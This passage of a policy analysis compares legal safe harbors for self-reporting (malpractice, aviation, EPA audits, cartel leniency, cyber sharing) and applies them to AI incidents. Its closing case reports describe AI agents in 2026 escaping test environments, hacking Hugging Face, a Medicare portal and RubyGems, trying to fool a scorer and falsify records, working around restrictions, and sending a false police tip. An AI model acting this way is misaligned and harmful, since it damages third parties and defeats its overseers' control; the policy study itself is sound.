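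Courts then made the privilege less certain. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold information that state law required it to put in an incident report. Two years later, the court took a more protective view, provided hospitals met their state reporting duties. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court allowed patients to obtain reports of harmful incidents because the state constitution gave them a right to such records.

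A federal privilege for AI incident reports could conflict with state law in the same way. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. If a lab gave the same account to the state and to a federal body under the privilege, a court would have to decide whether the privilege still applied. Congress could settle this in advance by specifying which documents the privilege covers and whether it overrides state disclosure laws.

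### Disclosure with compensation, and apologies without it

From 2001, the University of Michigan's health system investigated possible errors, told patients what it had found and offered compensation when its care had fallen short. When it believed the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended itself in court if necessary.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims before and after the hospitals had fully adopted this approach. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years, and average monthly liability costs fell by about 59%.

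The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years, so the program may not have caused the whole decline. But the study shows that a large organization can admit errors and pay for them without a surge in lawsuits. The health system employed its doctors and insured itself, so one organization could decide what to disclose and how much to pay. This would be harder for a hospital with independent doctors and several insurers.

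Most US states have passed apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence in a malpractice case. A few also cover admissions of fault. Legislators hoped that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested the effect of apology laws with eight years of claims data from a large malpractice insurer, covering 90% of the US doctors in one specialty. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, the laws had no substantial effect on the risk of a claim or the average payment. For other doctors, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. The researchers suggest that an apology can alert patients to an error they would otherwise have missed. Patients cannot use the apology in court, but they can look for other evidence.

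The results differ largely because Michigan offered patients money, while apology laws protected only the doctor's words. Michigan also investigated first, so it could tell patients what had happened and avoid paying when it had done nothing wrong. A doctor might apologize without any of this. An explanation and a fair offer could make a lawsuit unnecessary for patients who already suspected an error, while an apology alone might give other patients their first reason to call a lawyer.

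ASRS avoids conflict with victims' legal claims by excluding accidents. Most of its reports concern events in which nobody was hurt, so there is usually no one with grounds to sue. The FAA waives a penalty that it would otherwise impose, and injured passengers keep all their legal claims.

### What would carry over to AI labs

A government could copy several parts of ASRS for AI. It could send reports to a technical body with no power to punish labs, set a short deadline for filing, give reporters a dated receipt and exclude deliberate misconduct from protection. The body would need analysts who understand AI systems, and it would have to show reporters what it had done with their reports. If the system excluded serious accidents, as ASRS does, someone else would have to investigate them.

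The FAA's waiver would be harder to copy. The FAA can suspend a pilot's license over a violation that hurt nobody, so a waiver is valuable even after a near miss. A government would first have to make some harmless failures by AI labs punishable, such as releasing a model without a required test. It could then reduce the penalty for labs that reported them.

Removing names from reports also protects pilots better than it would protect AI labs. Denmark alone had more than 6,000 license holders in 2003, and a report about a wrong turn on a runway could have come from many of them. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. A detailed account of how a popular chatbot failed might identify its maker even if the name were removed, and an account vague enough to hide the maker might be useless to other labs. A body receiving AI reports would probably have to keep the full versions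 confidential and publish only general lessons, as Denmark's regulator did in its annual summaries.

Pilots also lose little if another airline learns from their mistakes, whereas disclosure would still hurt a lab competitively even if its fines were waived. For incidents that injure people, Michigan's approach may suit labs better than immunity, because a lab can limit its legal costs while still paying those it has harmed. That approach would do little for dangerous test results or near misses, which leave nobody to compensate.

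Lab employees are the closest equivalent to pilots. An engineer who accidentally turns off a safeguard could report it to an independent body, just as a pilot reports an altitude mistake to NASA. But the engineer may fear being fired more than being fined, and a promise from the regulator would not stop the lab from firing them. The lab would have to agree not to punish honest reports, as airlines do in their joint programs, or the law would have to forbid such punishment. This protection could also lead employees to report findings that a company wanted to keep secret. Boeing's test pilot knew about the 10-second delay six years before the first crash, but ASRS could have helped only if the pilot had been willing to report a confidential test result to NASA.

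## Studies of companies that report on themselves in environmental, antitrust and cyber law

Pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA receive the protection themselves. An AI safety finding usually belongs to a company, so a disclosure bargain would have to protect the company. US environmental, antitrust and cyber law already offer companies such bargains, and studies of them are the closest evidence there is for AI. Environmental and antitrust law fit Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting, but cyber law does not, because it protects companies that share information without penalizing those that don't.

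### The EPA's audit policy

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its audit policy in 1995, after companies complained that looking for their own violations was risky. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes companies that discovered illegal emissions from practices they had thought harmless, told regulators and received large fines. Regulators could not easily search for violations themselves. For example, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 possible leak points at its Texas facilities alone.

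An EPA fine has two parts. One recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule, and the other, the "gravity-based" part, punishes the company. Under the current policy (EPA 2000), a company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity-based part.

*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) explains the conditions of the EPA's policy on self-reported violations. The company must find the violation through an audit or a similar system for checking its own compliance, and no law or permit may have required that check. It must tell the EPA within 21 days and before the agency announces an inspection or anyone gives notice of a lawsuit. It must also correct the violation, normally within 60 days, repair any harm, take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or imminent danger and those that breached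 an earlier order or settlement. It also excludes repeat violations within three years at the same facility or five years at the owner's other facilities.

A company that found the violation without a systematic audit but meets the other eight conditions gets 75% off the gravity-based part of the penalty. The EPA also does not recommend criminal prosecution of companies that meet the applicable conditions. Companies still owe what they gained from the violation. A factory that skipped months of waste sampling must pay what the sampling would have cost, because otherwise it could break the rule on purpose, report itself and keep the savings.

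From 1995 to 2020, more than 10,000 companies and other organizations disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to EPA (2021). EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) reports 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners in fiscal 2025, covering 957 facilities.

The EPA has seldom used the exclusion for serious harm. In a statement quoted by EHS Daily Advisor, the agency said it had refused relief on that ground fewer than a dozen times in those first 25 years, including once after an employee's death and once after a release that forced an evacuation. Companies may rarely disclose such serious harm, or the EPA may not always notice it. Companies now disclose through an online portal that processes routine cases automatically. Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations* reports that in 2022 the agency's inspector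 general found that the screening could miss crimes and imminent hazards.

### Do inspections prompt confessions?

*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, used a comprehensive set of disclosures under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy to study when facilities report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for the violations they disclosed.

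Stafford found a similar pattern among 630,832 hazardous waste facilities. Facilities inspected in more of the previous five years were more likely to disclose a violation in 2001, and those not inspected at all in that period were less likely to. The link is likely but not certain, because other research on the policy found no evidence that inspections increased its use. Inspectors also choose which facilities to visit, and those they visit often may have more violations to disclose.

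Only 325 of the facilities in Stafford's data, or about 5 in every 10,000, disclosed a violation in 2001. Inspectors visited 3% of the facilities that year and found violations at about a third of those they visited. Inspectors concentrate on likely offenders, so the violation rate at other facilities was probably lower, but companies must still have left most violations unreported.

Differences between states allow a rough test of the two kinds of protection that a government could offer AI labs. Some states gave companies an evidentiary privilege for their environmental audits, some gave them immunity from civil penalties for what they disclosed, and many gave both. Stafford found that immunity raised the chance of disclosure and that privilege had no detectable effect. She suggests that privilege makes an audit less risky but gives a company no direct reason to report what it finds.

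The advantage of immunity was not statistically significant when Stafford looked only at the largest producers of hazardous waste, which resemble AI labs more than small producers do. Privilege may also have encouraged companies to look for violations and fix them without reporting them, which would not appear in a count of disclosures. Privilege could still be useful to a government that wants labs to investigate, but privilege alone probably won't let the government read the results.

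### How regulators treat companies that confess

Companies that disclose violations to the EPA seem to get fewer inspections, although the agency does not officially promise this. Stafford estimated how a disclosure in 2001 affected the chance of an inspection in 2002. Facilities that disclose are also the kind that regulators tend to inspect, so she modeled disclosure and inspection together. She used state immunity laws to separate the two, assuming that these laws affect whether a company discloses but not which facilities inspectors visit.

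On average, disclosure cut the chance of an inspection the next year by about four-fifths. For a typical facility with a recent violation on its record, the chance fell from about 15% to less than 0.1%. These estimates depend on the statistical model used and are based on only a few hundred disclosures, but such a large reduction could be worth more to a company than the discount on its fine.

Stafford worries that a company could confess to a small violation and then commit worse ones during what she calls an "enforcement holiday". Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) also found that regulators moved enforcement away from companies that confessed. But companies that confessed and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and improved their environmental performance, so Toffel and Short think they had earned the lighter treatment.

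Both can be right, since most companies may report in good faith while a few exploit the policy. Those few are a bigger concern in AI, where only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If one of them used a minor report to avoid scrutiny, the regulator would know much less about a large part of the industry. A regulator could reduce the penalty for a company that reports a problem but keep testing its models as often as before.

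### Confessing to small things

Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's audit policy between 1994 and 1999 with those that the agency found itself. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17.0% of those in ordinary enforcement. The average fine before any discount was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in the agency's administrative cases and more than $500,000 in court.

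In a case that the EPA publicized, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities. Of these, 511 were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Such failures can be dangerous, because firefighters need to know what is inside a burning building. But even when Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations of the same law, the fines suggested that the disclosed ones were less serious.

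The structure of the discount may explain much of this. A company that confesses is excused the gravity-based part of its fine and pays the rest, while one that stays silent risks the whole fine. Confessing therefore costs less on average only if the rest, as a share of the whole fine, is smaller than the chance of detection. The size of the fine makes no difference. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and the EPA waived the other $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, so confessing made sense if GTE saw more than about a 2% chance of detection. A company that had saved millions by not replacing its pollution controls would have had to pay those millions back even if it confessed.

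An AI regulator would face the same difficulty. Suppose a lab skips a required safety test, releases its model two months early and earns an extra $80 million. If the fine is $100 million and confessing removes only the $20 million meant as punishment, the lab will confess only if it thinks the chance of detection is above 80%. The regulator could also waive the other $80 million, but that would give labs a reason to skip the test and confess afterward.

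Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find, and companies may disclose them to distract the regulator from something worse. Private plaintiffs can sue over some pollution, and a company's confession to illegal emissions is more likely to help them than a confession to a missing form. The data could not show which explanation was right.

They also question whether a company should have to disclose at all. If it finds and repairs a leak, the public benefits even if the EPA never hears of it, so the agency could instead lower fines whenever a company's own audit helped uncover a violation. This works less well for AI safety findings, because other labs may have the same problem and cannot fix it until someone tells them.

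### The first to confess in a cartel

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. The US Justice Department offers immunity from criminal prosecution only to the first member that confesses and cooperates. In the vitamin cartel case of 1999, Rhône-Poulenc escaped a fine by cooperating, while Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million and BASF paid $225 million.

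The US Justice Department began offering antitrust leniency in 1978, but prosecutors decided case by case and only about one company a year applied. In 1993, the department made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation had begun, if it met the other conditions. The department also made leniency possible after an investigation had started, and it protected employees who cooperated. Applications rose to more than one a month.

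The offer works by making cartel members distrust one another. Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine and the authorities would find 10% of cartels without help. The expected fine for staying silent is then $10 million. If the company also sees a 30% chance that another member will confess first, the expected fine rises to $37 million, with $30 million from the risk of a confession and $7 million from the risk that the authorities find the cartel anyway. The offer has raised the probability of detection from 10% to 37% without requiring more investigators.

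Nathan Miller measured the effect of the reform in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using twenty years of Justice Department cases. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so a rise in discoveries could mean more cartels or better detection, an ambiguity that also affects pilots' reports. Miller therefore looked at how discoveries changed over time. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump immediately, and if it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find.

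The data followed that pattern. Using his model, Miller estimated that leniency raised the rate of detection by 62% and lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59%. These estimates depend on the model and on a single reform. Cartels learning to hide better could also explain the later fall, but not the jump. The study is still the best evidence from the three areas that a disclosure bargain can reduce the misconduct itself.

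Victims of a cartel can still sue a company that receives leniency from the US Justice Department, and the department expects the company to compensate them where possible. Cartel members normally owe three times the damage that the whole cartel caused. Since 2004, a company with leniency that helps victims with their lawsuits owes only the actual damage from its own sales. The Government Accountability Office found that the number of leniency applications was about the same in the six years before and after that change, though more of the later ones succeeded. Legislators could set the same condition for AI labs, reducing what a lab owes only if it helps the people it harmed with their lawsuits.

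### Could AI labs race to confess?

A lab whose chatbot gives dangerous advice has no co-conspirators who might betray it, but other people often know about the failure. Employees see test results, outside evaluators keep their own records, and customers save their conversations. Sometimes another company is the victim. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face separately reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent.

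A government could press labs to report quickly by protecting a lab only if it reports before anyone else does. The EPA's policy has a mild version of this rule, since a company loses the discount if an inspector or plaintiff acts first. Paying employees who report would increase the pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. If a lab thought there was a 30% chance that an employee would report an incident first, its chance of being detected would rise just as the cartel member's does.

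The comparison with cartels is also weaker because a lab that confesses usually gives evidence only against itself. When one cartel member gets immunity, its confession helps authorities punish the others, but full immunity for a lab would leave nobody to punish as a deterrent. A partial discount on the penalty, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model, would suit labs better.

Labs also should not have to race one another for protection. One cartel member's confession exposes the whole cartel, but a lab's report of a failure in its own model reveals little about how often a rival's model fails in the same way. The regulator therefore needs results from both labs, and if only the first to report received protection, the second would have a reason to keep its results secret.

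A race to report first also rewards companies for reporting hastily. The Justice Department deals with this by letting a company reserve its place with a "marker" while it investigates. An AI regulator could similarly accept a short first notice and require a full account later. Labs might respond to whistleblower payments by letting fewer employees see bad results, which would make the failures harder to fix. The confidential test logs that Ding proposes would limit that.

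### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

When hackers attack a company, its security staff may learn things that would help other companies block the same attack. Lawyers used to warn that sharing this information could lead to privacy suits or, if the companies were competitors, to antitrust trouble. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to remove those risks.

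The Act covers two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" describes an attack or a weakness, such as the internet address that malicious software contacts, a flaw that hackers exploit or a trick that gets employees to let them in. A "defensive measure" detects or blocks an attack, such as a filter for a particular malicious file. Companies may share both with one another or with the government for cybersecurity purposes, but they must first remove personal information that they know has no direct connection to the threat.

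Courts must dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing information under the Act's rules, or for monitoring its own systems to collect that information. A company that shares electronically with the government must generally use a system run by the Department of Homeland Security to get this protection. The Act also provides an antitrust exemption, preserves trade secret protection and shields the information from public records requests. Government agencies cannot use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities. Sharing remains voluntary, and a company that receives a warning has no new duty to act on it.

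This protection covers the act of sharing information, not the underlying security failure. If hackers steal customers' data, the company can tell others how the hackers got in without being liable for sharing that information, but customers can still sue it for weak security. An equivalent AI law would let a lab tell its competitors how users bypass its safeguards without being liable for the disclosure, while injured users could still sue.

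Few companies sent anything through the government's channel. In June 2018, the technology news site Nextgov reported that roughly 190 organizations outside the federal government were receiving the government's automated feed of threat indicators, but only six were contributing to it. In 2020, the department's inspector general cited the small number of contributors as one reason the quality of the information was limited.

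A 2024 report by the same office found that the number of indicators shared through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. A major cause was that one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns, so the fall does not measure companies' willingness to share. The office also found that the department had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The legal protection was in force throughout but could not make up for a poorly run system. Companies also share through private industry groups, which the Act covers but these figures exclude.

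### When the protection lapsed

The Act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress has since revived it through short-term spending bills, but it has lapsed several times. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend the Act to 2035, but by October 2026 the full House had not taken up the bill.

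A law approved in September 2026 set the Act to expire on December 11. On December 8, House lawmakers introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the Act again and fund the government until March 19 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Neither chamber had yet passed the bill.

If protection matters, companies should have shared less during each lapse, but nobody seems to have published figures on how much they shared. The closest evidence is an impression from Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding it.

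Even a good count would understate the value of protection, because companies expected Congress to renew the Act, one Senate bill would have covered the gap retroactively, and Daniel's members had already built their systems and agreements for sharing. Banks, utilities and other industries clearly value the protection. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they asked Congress in November 2026 to extend it to 2035. But companies can value protection for what they already share without sharing more because of it.

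### Protection with and without a threat

Companies disclosed most readily when staying silent was risky. Cartel members confess because another member might do so first, and polluters seem to confess more often after an inspection. Under the 2015 Act, a company that shares nothing breaks no law and still receives other companies' warnings, so it has little to gain by contributing. In 2022, Congress told the government to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious attacks within 72 hours. It also barred the use of those reports as evidence in lawsuits.

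The three laws cover different kinds of information, which makes it hard to isolate the role of detection by comparing them. A threat indicator mostly describes what a hacker did, so a company risked less by sharing one than a cartel member risks by confessing. Companies therefore had less need of legal protection, and the effort of sharing may have deterred them more than legal risk did. The studies within environmental and antitrust law are better evidence for the role of detection, since they compare companies under the same law or the same law before and after a reform.

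The threatened penalty also has to be large enough to matter. The EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years, but EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental agencies, objects in *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release* that the agency now relies almost entirely on administrative cases and rarely takes polluters to court. Administrative fines were far smaller than court fines in Pfaff and Sanchirico's data. If that is still true, a polluter has less to fear from detection and so less reason to accept the EPA's offer.

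For AI incidents that break a law or injure someone, a government could follow the environmental and antitrust examples. It would first make concealment risky, through inspections, preserved records and protection for employees who speak up, and then offer lighter penalties to labs that report. Most near misses and bad test results break no law, so labs that hide them are in the same position as companies that withhold cyber threat indicators. A promise of legal protection for those findings, such as the one the federal government made in late 2026 to companies that report incidents, will probably bring in few reports unless the government also requires them or gives labs something useful in return.

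## Case reports of how AI incidents came to light in 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were testing, training or using broke into other organizations' computer systems or sent those organizations false information. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Between July and October, the public learned that AI labs were involved. No government had offered the labs protection in return for reporting these incidents, so the cases give some idea of what becomes public without such an offer.

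| What happened | When it happened | When the lab noticed | When it told the affected party or an authority | When the public learned | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | July 11–13 | Warning signs from May 26; link to Hugging Face on July 20 | July 20 | July 16 (the breach), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
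| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | Australian government |
| Agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages | May 11 | Unknown | Not before September 11, according to outside researchers | May 12 (the attack), September 11 (the link to OpenAI) | RubyGems, then the researchers |
| OpenAI agents left about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki | Under way by June | Unclear | Unclear | September 4 | Outside researchers |
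| Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems | May | Late July, from the outside firm running the test | Date not public | September 18 | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google |
| Anthropic's Claude took unintended actions on real websites, with cases involving visa forms and a false tip to Philadelphia police | July (the tip) | Within about two months | About two months after the tip | October 9 | Anthropic |

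### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

The fullest account of any of these incidents is OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, published on August 26. It dates the first warning signs to May 26, when an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents taking a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took a compromised system offline, and the next day it told the software's maker about a flaw the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

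Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On July 16 it announced an attack by an autonomous agent and said it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another internal alert on July 19, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had collected. The two companies compared their findings on July 20 and realized they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

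OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood that the agents were working together. Legal protection would not have helped them recognize this, just as it does not help hospital staff recognize the errors they never report.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

On June 19, an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that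 runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and the government told the public on September 24 (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). OpenAI apologized. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), *AI Goes Off Script*, the company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

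The announcement came 97 days after the breach. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, at least 29 more passed before it sent the email, and the government took the last 14. Legal reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so a 15-day deadline would have shortened the delay by about two weeks. Better monitoring could have shortened it much more by detecting the breach sooner.

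### Incidents that outsiders found

RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts in May because someone was uploading hundreds of malicious packages. It announced this at the time but did not name a culprit. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, based on packages that anyone could download. Many had "oai" in the package name, the author's name or the email address, and the attack used tricks similar to those OpenAI agents had used on the German wiki.

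*OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the researchers could not see the agents' reasoning and that OpenAI said it was investigating. The evidence is strong but circumstantial. In a blog post with the same title as the researchers' report, Willison (2026) argued that if the researchers were right that OpenAI had never told RubyGems, then either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and decided not to tell the people affected.

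Three of the four researchers who wrote the wiki report also wrote the RubyGems report. With a colleague, they had rebuilt the wiki's deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. A day after the wiki report appeared, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

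Google learned of the Gemini incidents from a contractor, the testing firm Irregular. Sabin (2026) explains in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular was running a hacking exercise against a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies. In late July, Irregular notified the labs involved. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Google said it had contacted the affected companies.

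### Why the reporting laws did not apply

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Loss of control over a model, or the theft or alteration of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The term also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a single event will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

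None of the 2026 incidents is known to have injured anyone, so deception is the only part of the definition that might apply. The agents in the Hugging Face case tried to falsify records of their work, but according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, they were mostly trying to fool the program that scored their test and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A lawyer could argue that this still counts as deceiving the developer, but it would be harder to show that it made a catastrophe materially more likely.

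GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no incident of this kind has clearly met it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, so labs will have to report faster but not report more kinds of incident. The threshold is especially awkward for California's SB 53, whose purpose, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), is to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy.

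The European Union's rule is broader. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes some code and passwords may cause none of these. The European Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

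It is also unclear which models the duty covers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

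OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. The Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. That might make other labs hesitate to send reports that the law may not require. But if the Office had accepted the report, other labs would have learned that thin reports were enough. A regulator could avoid this dilemma by deciding in advance which incidents must be reported and what a report must contain.

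Other laws put little pressure on labs to disclose. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general US duty to disclose dangerous behavior by a model that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. State laws require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information, but most of these attacks did not expose any such information. Federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. Labs therefore faced few legal penalties that a safe harbor could have reduced.

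### What voluntary disclosure produced

Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to disclose as much as it did about Hugging Face. The technical report includes embarrassing details, such as the June decision to let the test continue, and sets out planned changes to security, monitoring and training. It also mentions that OpenAI's outside lawyers took part in the response, along with experts hired to assist them, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers so that opponents in a lawsuit cannot obtain the findings. OpenAI may therefore have a more detailed account that will stay private.

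Earlier statements were less complete. According to Calcalist, Reuters reported in late July that OpenAI's review had found more cases of agents escaping their test environments, and that one source said none was believed to have left OpenAI's own network. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents had also used other people's accounts on outside services, but said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. That may still be true, but the Medicare breach and the wiki posts had already happened, and the update would not have led readers to expect incidents like these.

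OpenAI also let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

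OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, but the outside investigators concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The difference matters to other labs trying to prevent similar incidents, because locking away the answers does not stop an agent that wants to learn how the scorer works. In its technical report, published the same day as the investigators' report, OpenAI still described the agents as trying to steal solutions.

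OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records dated from July 7 or later. This excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they say those agents were often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

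The investigators also acknowledged a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with labs, and they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back. But OpenAI asked this team back twice and gave them more data to fill gaps they had pointed out, and a company forced to admit investigators might be less helpful.

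Casar (2026), a member of Congress, told OpenAI that its answers to an earlier letter were insufficient because it had not released the logs he had requested.

Anthropic reported its own incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which said that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, apparently judging by the damage done, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One incident involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", *Fortune* reported in October.

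Outsiders can compare two accounts of one incident. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis in October, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It is harder for a lab to leave things out when an outside tester has its own records.

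### What moved the labs to speak

Labs disclosed incidents fastest when someone else already had the evidence. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after working it out. By then, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and might well have identified the company on their own. In the Medicare case, where the victim had noticed nothing, OpenAI took about a month to send an email. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts this difference, but the Hugging Face breach was also far more serious, which alone was reason to act quickly.

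OpenAI discussed the wiki incident only after a Reuters story, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behavior and promised to publish its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding details about the Hugging Face incident within days of the announcement, and that OpenAI promised a technical report in response.

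One disclosure also led to others. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its old records and found more incidents. In August, it published an incident from tests run by Irregular and mentioned that other labs had related ones. After that, Google's silence was easier to notice, and a journalist had a reason to ask about it.

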